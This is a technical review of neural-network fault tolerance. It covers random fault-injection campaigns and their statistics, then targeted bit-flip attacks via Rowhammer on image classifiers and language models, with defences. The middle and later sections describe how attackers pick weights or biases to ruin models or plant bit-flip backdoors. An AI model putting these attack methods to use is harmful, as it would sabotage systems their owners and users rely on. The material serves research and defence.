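Having many parameters does not make up for the lack of a proof that a language model can survive damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) found that random bit flips occasionally ruined the predictions of OPT-125M, which has about 125 million parameters, and traced some of these failures to a single bit.

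## Experiments with random faults

When a network is too large for a proof of fault tolerance, engineers inject faults and count how often the output is wrong. A series of these trials is called a fault-injection campaign. Most campaigns pick their faults at random because radiation and wear also affect bits at random. The result is an average that depends heavily on how the experimenter set up the campaign.

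### Designing a campaign

The experimenter first needs a fault model, a rule for what goes wrong in each trial. The most common rule is to flip one random bit. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that real faults may flip several bits or cluster in time and place, but leaves these cases out because modelling them takes detailed knowledge of the hardware. Single-flip experiments also cannot find pairs of flips that are harmful only together.

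Experimenters must also choose where to inject faults: in the weights, in the activations (the values that neurons send on), or in the chip's logic. A flipped activation usually affects only one calculation, unlike a flipped weight. Experiments that leave out some locations can miss the most dangerous bits. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) tested a network with integer weights but left out its scale factors because there are so few of them. But a scale factor multiplies every weight that shares it, and *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in one as rare but potentially catastrophic. For example, if a layer has 200,000 eight-bit weights, a 32-bit scale factor and an eight-bit zero point (the integer that stands for zero), the last two take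 up 40 of the layer's 1.6 million bits, so only about one random flip in 40,000 hits them.

Campaigns also differ in how closely they imitate a chip. Software tools change weights or activations in a running network. They are fast and work before the chip exists, but they miss faults in the chip's other operations, such as computing memory addresses. Instruction-level tools flip bits in the registers of a real graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks, so they also capture crashes caused by wrong addresses. Simulators of the chip's internal design model faults more accurately, but Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, point out that they can be orders of magnitude slower and that the designs of the newest GPUs are usually secret. A radiation beam produces real faults in a real chip, but it is expensive, hard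 to repeat, and seldom reveals which bit a particle hit.

An experiment can inject one fault per run or give each bit a fixed probability of a fault. The first method measures how likely a single fault is to do harm. With the second, a larger network gets more faults, as it would on a real chip, so a network can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) instead selects each weight or activation with a set probability and flips exactly one bit in it. This gives a 32-bit number the same chance of a fault as an eight-bit one, although it has four times as many bits for a particle to hit.

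Finally, the experimenter decides what counts as harm. Accuracy is easy to understand, but a fault that corrects one answer and spoils another leaves it unchanged. Counting every change in the top class avoids this, but treats a truck mistaken for a van the same as a truck mistaken for a bird. Many studies report silent data corruption, a wrong output without a crash or warning, but they define "wrong" differently. Chai and colleagues count any change in a language model's output as wrong, even if the meaning stays the same. The task also matters, because a network whose accuracy is already close to chance has little to lose. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports little measurable effect from faults on a multilingual test where the models scored this low.

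### How many trials are enough

Trying every possible fault is seldom practical, so most campaigns take a random sample, as an opinion poll does. Bires and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Leveugle and others for the sampling theory. The usual formula for the number of trials is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1)/(t²·p(1 − p)))

where N is the number of possible faults, e the acceptable error, t a constant set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95%) and p the expected probability of failure. Experimenters who do not know p set it to 0.5, which gives the largest n. For an error of 1 percentage point,

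t²·p(1 − p)/e² = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 9,604

For very large N, the formula gives this number. For 90 million possible faults it gives 9,603, so the number of faults to inject hardly depends on the size of the network. With a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points it gives 1,537, so Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected 1,550 flips into each set of parameters in their network.

A margin of error of 1 percentage point is too large when failures are rare. If 0.3% of faults cause a failure, an estimate with that margin cannot distinguish the network from one that never fails. Measuring a rate of 0.3% to within a tenth of its value takes about 128,000 trials.

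A more serious problem appears when a few bits are fatal and the rest are harmless. Suppose that a network has 90 million bits and that flipping any one of ten of them ruins it. Each random flip has a chance of 1 in 9 million of hitting one of the ten. The probability that 9,604 random flips hit at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/9,000,000)⁹⁶⁰⁴ ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.1%. In 999 campaigns out of 1,000, the experimenter would see no failures at all. The estimate of 0% would also be correct to within 1 point, since the true rate is about 0.00001%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten bits, the experimenter would have to test about 23 million different bits.

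Better sampling methods reduce the computation needed to estimate the average, but they do not remove this limitation. TreeFI, by Bires and colleagues, uses the fact that a bit flip's effect depends on the number it changes. It sorts a layer's values into intervals in which flipping a given bit has a similar effect, then chooses how many faults to inject into each. On a small image classifier, it needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier method. The team also tested every possible single flip in the activations, and TreeFI's estimates stayed within the 1% target.

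The number of injections in an interval is proportional to W·√(r(1 − r)), where W is the share of values in that interval and r is a risk score between 0 and 1. The square root is largest at r = 0.5 and falls towards zero as r approaches 1, so an interval where almost every flip looks dangerous gets few injections, especially if it contains few values. This makes sense for estimating an average, because more trials in such intervals would barely change the estimate, but someone looking for the worst bits would test those intervals first.

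### Early campaigns on image classifiers

Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) ran one of the first large campaigns, reported in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*. They simulated chips built to run neural networks and injected faults into four image classifiers of the time. Faults in the chip's memory buffers mattered a great deal, because the chip may read a faulty value in a buffer many times and so spread one fault to many calculations, while it reads a faulty value in its arithmetic circuits only once.

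*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (2025), a retrospective by the same team, summarises the results. The team had injected 3,000 random faults into each hardware component, one per run. In NiN, a 12-layer network, 1.62% of faults changed the top class with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and 0.28% did with 16-bit ones. For AlexNet, the figures were 0.38% and 0.32%. Later campaigns compiled in the retrospective mostly found rates between 0.1% and 1%, though they used different fault models and number formats.

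The number format made more difference than the choice of network. One 32-bit format with 21 bits before the binary point had a failure rate 260 times higher than another with five. This gap is plausible because the top bit represents about a million in the first format and 16 in the second. The retrospective's introduction calls these formats floating-point, but its list of tested formats shows that they are fixed-point.

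Ares, a software tool from 2018, extended this work by systematically testing how a chip's design affects a network's resilience. BinFI, from 2019, addressed the blind spot more directly. It relies on the assumption that a larger change to a value does at least as much harm as a smaller one. If flipping a middle bit is harmless, the lower bits should be harmless too, so the tool needs to test only the higher ones. By repeatedly halving the range, it can find the boundary between harmless and critical bits in a 32-bit value in about five trials instead of 32. Li and colleagues reported that BinFI found 99.56% of the safety-critical bits and that 99.63% of the bits it flagged were critical. Random injection did much worse and required more computation. The assumption can fail, however, and an attacker may need only a few missed bits.

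### Clipping implausible values

Since most harmful flips produce an enormous number, one defence is to look for values that the network would not normally compute. Li and colleagues recorded the range of each layer's activations on representative inputs, widened it by 10% to allow for new inputs, and flagged any value outside it. In their tests, this caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the answer.

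*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) describes Ranger, which corrects out-of-range values instead of reporting them. The engineer first records the normal ranges of activations and then adds a step that clips activations to those ranges. Ranger clips the outputs of activation functions and of some other layers, because faults can also occur in the calculations between activation functions.

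Suppose a neuron normally sends values between 0 and 12, and a fault makes it send 10³⁰. Ranger lowers this to 12. If the next neuron gives that value a weight of 0.05, the fault shifts that neuron's sum by at most 0.6 instead of 5 × 10²⁸. Masking and margins can often absorb an error of that size. Li and colleagues report that Ranger improved resilience by a factor of 3 to 50 across eight networks, without losing accuracy and with negligible extra computing time.

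Clipping also limits how wrong a transmitted value can be, a limit that the proofs in the previous section had to assume. This works only if the fault happens before the clipping step and the step itself is intact. Ranger does not correct errors that stay within the range, such as a fault that changes 0.1 to 11, and an attacker who knows the range can look for such faults. A tighter range would stop more of them, but would also clip correct values and reduce accuracy.

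Some activation functions limit their own output. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues compared the unbounded ReLU with two S-shaped functions in a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. They counted how many pixels changed class after a single bit flip. Both bounded functions lowered the average error, but they also lowered the intact network's score from 88.5 with ReLU to 84.8 and 82.7. This score gives more weight to rare classes such as road markings.

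The same campaign shows how surplus parameters can make a network look more fault-tolerant in a test. The team removed the least useful parts, which cut the ReLU version from 31 million parameters to about 320,000. A random flip then did more damage on average because it was more likely to hit something important. However, the smaller network also has about a hundredth as many parameters for radiation to hit. If every bit is equally likely to flip, the smaller network fails more often overall only if each flip has become about a hundred times as harmful.

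### Number formats and lookup networks

Bacellar and colleagues (2026) compared how well different kinds of network tolerate random bit flips. They flipped each stored bit with the same probability and repeated this about 100 times for each setting. The tasks were small ones for low-power devices: recognising digits, clothes and spoken keywords, and detecting unusual machine sounds. Networks with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point weights dropped to chance at about one flip per 100,000 bits. Networks whose weights are only +1 or −1 kept usable accuracy up to about one flip per 1,000 bits. A flip changes such a weight by 2, so it can't make the weight enormous.

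The most resilient networks were made of lookup tables instead of weights. Each table reads a few binary inputs and returns a stored 0 or 1. A table with six inputs has 64 entries, one for each input pattern, so flipping an entry changes the output for only that pattern. In the last layer, the network counts the 1s that each class receives, so a single wrong table there changes the count by only one. These networks lost about 2% accuracy with 10% of their stored bits flipped, and about 8% with 20% flipped. In the ordinary image and sound networks used for comparison, accuracy collapsed when 1% of the bits, or slightly more, were flipped.

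This is strong evidence about random flips in small networks. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet replaced large image networks or transformers entirely with lookup tables. They also assume that bits flip independently, which is not true when, for example, a whole row of memory fails. Real inputs use some table entries much more often than others, and an attacker would naturally target those rather than spread the flips evenly.

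Bacellar and colleagues found that with one flip per 100,000 bits, a digit-reading network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% accuracy, while one with 64 lost very little. They attribute this to errors that add up across a neuron's inputs, but a simpler explanation may be that the wide network gets more flips at the same fault rate. It has about 813,000 weights, so on average eight of them have their top exponent bit flipped. The narrow network has about 51,000 weights, and in roughly 60% of runs none of them has that bit flipped. Testing both networks with the same number of flips would separate the two explanations.

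Oddly, networks with an even number of layers partly recovered in the experiments when every stored bit flipped. The first layer returns the opposite of each correct value, so the second layer looks up the opposite entry in its table, which is also inverted. If opposite entries originally held opposite values, as is common in trained tables, the two reversals cancel and the answer is correct.

### Language models

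Two campaigns from 2026 tested language models at different levels. Huang and colleagues used software to inject faults into three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, on 13 tasks that included multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Each trial flipped one bit in a weight or an activation, and the team ran ten trials per input in each setting. They also varied when the fault occurred, because a language model first processes the whole prompt and then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

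Averaged over the three models, the largest loss of accuracy was 4.25 points on the multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on the tasks that required a longer answer. Multiple-choice answers depended almost entirely on the first token, so faults in activations did the most harm while the model was computing that token and had almost no effect afterward. In longer answers, early mistakes tended to do more harm than later ones because the model generates each token from the ones before it. On one mathematics problem, faults were harmless at most points in the answer, but at two tokens they cut accuracy by up to 10%.

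The average also hid large differences between bits. The models used 16-bit numbers, and flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a number by 65,536. On yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84.0% without faults and 82.7% with a random flip in an activation during prompt processing. When the flip always hit the top exponent bit, accuracy fell to 62.8%. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, and a sixteenth of the 21-point loss is 1.3 points, so this bit alone can account for the whole average loss. However, the figures for single bit positions seem noisy, because flips at some other positions gave scores above the fault-free one, as high as 92.9%.

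Huang and colleagues ranked number formats from most to least resilient as integers, float16, float32 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits as float32. A flip of the top exponent bit is equally severe in both, but a random flip hits that bit one time in 16 in bfloat16 and one time in 32 in float32. Float32 has this advantage only if each run has one flip. If the fault probability per bit is the same in both formats, a float32 model gets twice as many flips because it has twice as many bits, so its top exponent bits flip as often as those of a bfloat16 model.

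Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the registers of a GPU while it ran six smaller models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, a single flip caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs. Many of these failures were crashes that would have been missed by injecting faults only into weights and activations. More than 90% of the crashes had an identifiable cause, such as an invalid memory address. Among the silent errors they traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. In one case, a flip changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷.

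With eight flips, 85.6% of runs went wrong. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run go wrong, the expected figure would be 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%. The close match suggests that random flips rarely make each other's effects much worse or better. It is little evidence about deliberately chosen combinations, because eight random flips would almost never produce one.

The choice of inputs can also make a model look more robust. For some tasks, Chai and colleagues tested single examples that the model consistently answered correctly without faults. A wrong answer is then easy to attribute to the fault, but a much smaller disturbance might cause an error on a question where the model only narrowly preferred the correct answer.

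### Using the average

The average is useful for predicting accidental failures because multiplying it by the rate at which faults occur gives the expected failure rate. According to Li and colleagues, the strictest level of the ISO 26262 standard for cars allows the chip that runs the network fewer than ten failures from such faults per billion hours. If a chip suffered 1,000 random bit flips in that time, NiN's 1.62% failure rate in 32-bit numbers would mean that about 16 of them changed the top class, which exceeds the limit. With the 0.28% rate in 16-bit numbers, about three would. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the injected faults match real ones and the test inputs match those the car meets.

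A campaign without any failures also limits how many fatal bits there can be. After 9,604 harmless flips, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the bits are fatal on the tested inputs. In the network with 90 million bits, about 28,000 could still be fatal. Random faults would seldom hit them, but an attacker who can choose where the faults land needs to find only one. If the attacker can also choose the input, bits that were harmless in every trial may become fatal, because the trials only showed that flipping them did not overcome the margins of ordinary inputs.

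## Searches for the most damaging faults

A fault can be far more likely to damage a network if an attacker chooses where it lands. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) estimated that flipping one random bit in VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, has at least a 1.3% chance of destroying more than a tenth of its accuracy. The chance rises to 42% if the attacker can target the top exponent bit but knows nothing about the weights. An attacker who can also read the weights can test flips on a copy beforehand and pick one that causes such a loss.

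### Single flips that ruin a network

Hong and colleagues tested 19 image classifiers that store their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. They measured damage by the relative accuracy drop, the share of its original accuracy that a network loses. For example, a fall from 80% to 60% accuracy is a relative drop of 25%. They called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits causes a relative drop of more than 10%.

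"Terminal Brain Damage" (Hong et al., 2019) tested eight small digit-reading networks by flipping every bit of every parameter. The same test on VGG16 would have taken 942 days, so the study used shortcuts for the larger networks. For the five largest, it flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters and measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images. Flipping other bits can also do harm, so the reported shares of vulnerable parameters in these networks may be a little too low.

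In 18 of the networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable, and in the remaining one, 99% were. Every network also had at least one flip that destroyed more than 90% of its accuracy.

The top exponent bit caused most of the damage, because it is 0 in a typical trained weight and flipping it multiplies the weight by more than 10³⁸. The next three exponent bits are already 1 in weights between about 0.00003 and 2 in magnitude, so flipping one of them only shrinks the weight towards zero, and the network loses at most that weight's normal contribution. Hong and colleagues counted 0-to-1 and 1-to-0 flips separately for five networks, and all of the roughly 1.56 million harmful flips in those networks changed a 0 to a 1.

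About half of the parameters were vulnerable because the damage depends on the weight's sign. An enormous positive weight usually produces an enormous positive sum, which a ReLU neuron passes on, while an enormous negative weight produces a negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a similar function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable parameters in one digit-recognition network rose from 50% to 99%.

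Doubling the width of every layer in that digit network didn't help. The share of vulnerable parameters stayed at 50%, but their number grew from 10,972 to 42,812 because a network twice as wide has about four times as many weights. In the crash proofs, extra neurons reduce the damage if each one contributes less. Here, every extra positive weight is another target, because its original size hardly matters once the flip has multiplied it by 10³⁸. One large network, InceptionV3, seemed slightly more robust than the others, with 41% of its parameters vulnerable. But it contains extra classifiers that only run during training, and without them the share was 46.5%. Segee had warned in 1992 that unused parameters make a network seem more fault tolerant than it is.

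Hong and colleagues also put a ceiling on activations, much as Ranger later did. Setting the ceiling at the largest value each layer produced on normal images cut the share of vulnerable parameters in AlexNet from 47% to 5% without reducing accuracy. A lower ceiling of 6 cut it to 3%, but the intact network's accuracy dropped from 56.5% to 39.8%. The drop from 47% to 5% is almost a ninefold improvement against random flips, but it does little to stop an attacker who chooses which bit to flip, since 5% of AlexNet's 61 million parameters is still about 3 million targets. Storing weights as eight-bit integers worked better in a small digit-recognition network, where Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable parameters.

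### How a gradient points to the worst bits

To ruin a network with eight-bit weights, an attacker therefore usually needs several flips, and there are far too many combinations to try. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, narrowed the search with the gradient. FGSM uses the gradient to find out which way to push each pixel, and their method uses it to find out which stored bits matter most. For each bit,

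estimated change in loss = (∂L/∂w) × (change that the flip makes in the weight w)

where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss as the weight changes. Take an eight-bit weight stored as 3 with a scale factor of 0.01, so that w is 0.03, and suppose the slope is −2. Flipping the top bit lowers the weight by 1.28, for an estimated rise in the loss of 2.56. Flipping the next bit raises the weight by 0.64, which should lower the loss. Flipping the last bit lowers the weight by 0.01 and adds only 0.02. The top bit is clearly the one to try, and since it always makes the largest change, such searches mostly end up choosing top bits.

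The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weight, but the flip changes the weight by more than 40 times its own size, so the estimate may be inaccurate. The search therefore tests the highest-ranked bit in each layer by flipping it in a copy of the network, measuring the actual loss on some sample images, and restoring the bit. It keeps only the flip that raised the loss most, recalculates all the gradients for the damaged network, and repeats the process until the accuracy is low enough.

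This search is greedy, like Segee's removal of one weight after another, and can miss harmful combinations in the same way. The number of flips it needs is therefore an upper limit on the smallest number that would cause the same damage, and a network that withstands the flips it finds may still fail under those found by a better search.

### The 13-flip result

The best-known result of this search concerns ResNet-18, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Rakin and colleagues reduced it to random guessing by flipping 13 of its 93.5 million stored bits, the median number of flips in five trials with different sample images. They counted an attack as complete once accuracy fell below 0.2%. They report in their summary that accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, but 69.8% is the accuracy of the original floating-point network. The eight-bit version they attacked started at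 69.50%.

They also flipped 100 random bits in the same network, which lowered its accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. They give no figure for 13 random flips, but if each did about the same harm, 13 would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 points, compared with 69 points for the 13 chosen flips.

Larger networks didn't need more flips. ResNet-50 has more than twice as many stored bits as ResNet-18 and needed 11 flips, and AlexNet, with 489 million bits, needed 17. The counts vary from trial to trial. One small network for CIFAR-10 took 8 flips with one set of sample images and 31 with another, so a difference of a few flips between two networks means little. Storing weights in six or four bits instead of eight made no consistent difference.

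The damage also depends on which layer the flips are in. In a version of VGG16 for CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer alone reduced accuracy to chance, while 20 in the last layer alone left it at 84.6%. An error in the first layer passes through all the others and can grow along the way, as the bounds for deep networks in the proofs allow. Rakin and colleagues caution that this explanation may not apply to every design. In ResNets, whose shortcut connections let values skip layers, the search spread its flips more evenly across layers.

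Attacks on a network's weights seldom drive accuracy much below chance. Attacks on the input can, because the attacker can compute a separate change for each image and make the network misclassify nearly all of them. Damaged weights are the same for every image, and a network that gives useless answers to everything is still sometimes right by luck.

### Attacks that need less knowledge

The search by Rakin and colleagues requires full access to the weights and a batch of 128 or 256 images. The images need no labels, because the search treats the intact network's outputs as correct. It also assumes that the attacker can flip every bit it selects. *DeepHammer* (2020) dropped this last assumption. Its search uses a record of which bits in the machine's memory can flip, and in which direction, to look for the most damaging flips that the hardware allows.

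Keeping a network's weights secret does not always protect it from these searches. Many developers start from a public network, keep its early layers unchanged and train only the rest for their own task. Hong and colleagues built such networks for recognising traffic signs and flowers. Every vulnerable parameter they found in the copied layers of the public network was also vulnerable in the new one. An attacker could find targets by studying the public network alone.

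Other attacks need neither images nor gradients. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes one called B3FA, which needs only part of the weights and picks the sign bits of large ones. The effect of a sign flip depends on the number format. In a floating-point weight, it turns 0.03 into −0.03, and Hong and colleagues found that no single flip of this kind caused severe damage. In an 8-bit two's-complement integer, the sign bit is the top bit, so flipping it moves the weight by 128 steps, half of the range.

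Abumandour and colleagues then developed CoarseHammer, an attack that requires no knowledge of the weights. It exploits the fact that networks with eight-bit weights store some other values in more bits. Convolutional networks (the usual design for images) commonly keep their biases as 32-bit integers, and language models keep the weights of their normalisation steps, which rescale the values between layers, in a high-precision format. These parts are so small that shrinking them would save almost no memory.

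Suppose the scale factor for such a bias is 0.0002. Flipping bit number 20, counting from zero at the bottom, changes the bias by 2²⁰ × 0.0002, or about 210. A flip can change an eight-bit weight with a scale of 0.01 by at most 1.28, and flipping any of the top 19 bits of the bias changes it by more than that. The bias also affects its neurons on every input. An attacker can therefore accept nearly any flip that lands in the biases, and needs to know only the network's architecture to locate them.

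In ResNet-18, the team found that a single random bit flip in a high-precision part lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one in the eight-bit weights lowered it by a median of zero. The eight-bit parts hold 90% to 99.8% of the bits in the six convolutional networks the team tested, so random flips mostly hit harmless bits. After up to 64 random flips, median accuracy had barely changed in five of the six.

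| Attack | What the attacker must know | Which bits must flip |
|---|---|---|
| Best single flip (Hong and colleagues) | The weights, or a public network that shares them | One exact bit |
| Gradient-ranked search (Rakin and colleagues) | Architecture, weights and a few unlabelled images | Every bit on the list |
| *DeepHammer* | The same, plus which bits in the memory can flip | A list drawn from those bits |
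| B3FA | Architecture and part of the weights | Every bit on the list |
| CoarseHammer (Abumandour and colleagues) | Architecture | Almost any bits in the small high-precision parts |

The networks in the CoarseHammer tests included four language models, versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Before the attack, they scored 56% to 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Up to 64 random flips in the targeted parts reduced each model's score to 25% in at least 81.5% of runs. The same number of flips spread over the whole model reduced it to 25% in at most 12.5% of runs.

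The top exponent bit may again explain much of this. Each 32-bit floating-point number has one, so 64 random flips have an 87% chance (1 − (31/32)⁶⁴) of hitting at least one top exponent bit. That is close to the lowest success rate among the four models. With the Llama model's remaining weights compressed to six or four bits, the attack still succeeded in 96% of runs.

### Whether the memory can really flip these bits

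Most of these attacks rely on Rowhammer, a weakness of ordinary computer memory. The memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that accesses some rows of cells very often can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until bits flip. Those rows may belong to another program, so an attacker can change the network's weights without permission by running a program on the same machine. This is a realistic threat where cloud customers share computers. In 2025, GPUHammer extended the technique to the memory of graphics processors.

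Hong and colleagues first tried their attack on real memory, but concluded that findings from their own chips would be hard to generalise. The results they report come from simulations based on published records of which bits had flipped in 12 memory setups. In one simulation, on VGG16, the attacker had no control over where in the program's memory the flips landed. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs per setup caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 10%, with a high of 24 runs on one setup and a low of one run on another. The program crashed in only six of the 300 runs, because the network's weights took up most of its memory. All these figures apply to 32-bit weights, in which a single random flip can do great damage.

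Attacks on eight-bit weights depend much more on how vulnerable the memory is. Abumandour and colleagues cite measurements on 40 modules of DDR4, a common type of memory, in which between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits could flip, with a median of 33. A gibibyte of memory contains 262,144 pages, the blocks in which a computer allocates memory. At the median rate, an attacker who wants to flip one particular bit of a page can expect about nine of those pages to have a weak spot in the right position. In the least vulnerable module, the expected number is 0.03. An attack that must flip 13 exact bits then has practically no chance of success, whereas CoarseHammer needs a weak spot under any of thousands of bits.

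Their formula makes exact lists of bits look harder to flip than this, because it assigns each wanted bit a separate share of the memory. For 13 bits on the median module, it gives odds of less than one in 10,000, but the odds are above 99% if every bit can use any free page. CoarseHammer therefore has a real advantage on memory with few weak cells, but a much smaller one on the typical module of that survey. The team's simulated comparison covered memory with 0.01 to 10 flippable bits per million, all below the median. At the lowest rate, CoarseHammer reduced networks to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, while the search by Rakin and colleagues, *DeepHammer* and B3FA never did.

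CoarseHammer was also tested on a real desktop computer with up-to-date software and the memory's built-in protection switched on. The median attack reduced the accuracy of all four language models to 25%. ResNet-50 fell from 96.1% to 21.6% on CIFAR-10, and the other convolutional networks in the test ended at or near chance. On average, more than 60 bit flips landed in the targeted parts of each language model, well above the 10 to 20 that other researchers have given as a typical limit for well-protected memory. The test used only one machine, which ran the networks from its main memory, and did not cover chips that keep the high-precision parts in their own internal memory.

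### Faults that prepare a failure on a chosen input

A fault that wrecks a network is easy to notice, so an attacker may prefer one that leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged and causes an error only on an input the attacker chooses. An accuracy test averages over thousands of ordinary inputs, so it is very unlikely to detect this kind of fault.

Hong and colleagues looked for single bit flips that made a network misread one particular unaltered picture as a class they had chosen, while overall accuracy fell by less than 5% in relative terms. In a small digit network, 141 parameters had a bit whose flip turned a chosen 4 into a 6. In a version of AlexNet for CIFAR-10, about 8,000 parameters had such a bit for one pair of classes. A 5% relative drop would lower the digit network's accuracy from 95.7% to about 91%, which an owner who remembered the old figure would notice. The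 counts would be smaller under a stricter limit.

A backdoor is a hidden association that makes the network give the attacker's answer for any input that carries a certain trigger. Targeted Bit Trojan, a 2020 attack that Rakin also worked on, plants a backdoor by flipping bits in the weights after training. The network behaves normally without the trigger, so testing it on clean images reveals very little. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would reveal the flips, and reloading that copy would remove them.

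When faults occur during training, there is no clean copy of the trained network to compare with the faulty one. In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who disturbs the computer while someone fine-tunes a network (trains it a little further). They picked a target class, such as the great grey owl. For 90% of the owl pictures, they forced all the ReLU outputs of one layer to zero, so the network learned to associate an all-zero layer with owls. The faults stopped after training, and the finished network ran on sound hardware.

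To use the backdoor, the attacker takes any picture and alters it slightly until the layer's outputs come close to zero. The method minimises the sum of two quantities,

L = L_out + (1 − SSIM)

where L_out measures how far the layer is from all zeros, and SSIM is a score of similarity between the altered picture and the original, equal to 1 when they are identical. This step requires access to the finished network's weights.

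After one pass through the training data with faults in a late layer, 98.3% of the altered pictures fooled VGG-19, a close relative of VGG16. Its accuracy on normal pictures fell from 72.38% to 72.33%. With faults in an early layer, only 7% of the altered pictures fooled it. ResNet-50 needed ten passes to reach 97.9%, according to the results table, but the text gives 82.25% for what seems to be the same case. DenseNet-121 reached 88.9%, but it never gave the target class a probability above 10%, so a user who checked the network's confidence could have become suspicious.

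The experiment lacks a comparison that would show how much the faults contributed. Ordinary adversarial inputs can push an intact network towards a chosen class, and the input-only attack that Martínez-Mejía and colleagues list for comparison succeeded more than 99% of the time on the same three designs. They define a check for whether the undamaged network still classifies the altered picture correctly, but they report only how often the faulted network failed. The pictures may look better than those of other attacks, as they claim, but part of the success might have been possible without any fault.

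### Defences and the attacks they faced

Rakin and colleagues found that adversarial training, with flipped bits in place of altered images, did not help as a defence. They trained a network on its normal loss together with its loss after the search had flipped one bit, choosing a new bit for every batch. They then tested it against an adaptive attack by running the search again on the trained network. They attributed the failure to the size of the search space, since a network trained to tolerate a few flips among 93 million bits still has other bits that ruin it when flipped.

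Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, instead tried to make the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights in general. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Their training method penalizes strong curvature. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this reduced the share of tested parameters in which flipping a single bit could do harm from 43% to 37%. This makes a random flip slightly less dangerous, but still leaves millions of targets for an attacker who needs only one.

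The gain was larger against the gradient-ranked search. When Pranto and colleagues ran the search on the defended networks, the number of flips needed rose from 13 to 31 for ResNet-18 and from 11 to 29 for ResNet-50. This test was also adaptive, in the sense that the attack used the defended network's own gradients. The increase matters if the memory allows only 10 to 20 flips. However, Pranto and colleagues report one figure per network without the spread between trials, which could be fourfold in the original experiments.

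The same team combined its training with RADAR, a defence that stores checksums for groups of weights and repairs the groups that no longer match. Fifteen bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.3% to 0.2%, and RADAR restored it to 60.2% on its own and to 64.9% with the new training. Pranto and colleagues call the flips random, but a search probably chose them, since random flips would hardly ever reduce accuracy this much. They report no attack designed to get around the checksums.

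Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, aimed at the weights that a search would pick first. For a weight in an eight-bit network, they define the damage from flipping its top bit as

d = |∂L/∂w| × 128·s

where s is the scale factor of the layer. In an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the total. LEAN's training reduces both factors. It lowers the gradients of the most sensitive weights, and it shrinks unusually large weights, because the largest weight in a layer determines s for the whole layer. If one weight of 1.27 makes s equal to 0.01, a flip of the top bit moves every weight in the layer by 1.28. If training halves that one weight and it is still the largest, the flip moves all of them by only 0.64. According to Rahaman and Bhunia, this second effect does most of the work.

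On nine combinations of network and image collection, ten further passes of training cut the number of weights above the original danger threshold by a factor of 5 to 13 and changed accuracy by no more than half a point. On three small language models, the number fell by a factor of 1.7 to 5.3. When the most sensitive 1% of weights were also protected by an error-correcting code (extra stored bits that let the computer repair flips), the ResNet-18 withstood 300 chosen flips in all three training runs and kept 94% accuracy after 500 in two of them. A normally trained network and one with Hessian-aware training, both with the same code, had fallen to chance accuracy by 300 flips.

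The attacker in these tests could see the weights, the gradients and the error-correcting code, but the attack was not fully adaptive. Rahaman and Bhunia did not simulate the code. They counted every flip in a protected bit as repaired, assuming that no group of 127 bits would collect more than 12 errors, the most the code can correct, before a repair takes place. The tests therefore excluded an attacker who uses knowledge of the code to try to put 13 flips into one group.

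Most of these defences protect the weights because the gradient-ranked search targets them, but CoarseHammer targets biases instead. Abumandour and colleagues found that Ranger, which clips activations to their normal range, did not lower the attack's success rate on any of the six convolutional networks. A damaged bias pushes its neurons to the top or bottom of their range on every input, and Ranger still allows those values. Separate limits for each group of neurons lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 90% to 66.5%, but left it above 96% on the other networks. The team also argues that RADAR would miss the attack because its checksums cover the top bits of the eight-bit weights, but did not test this.

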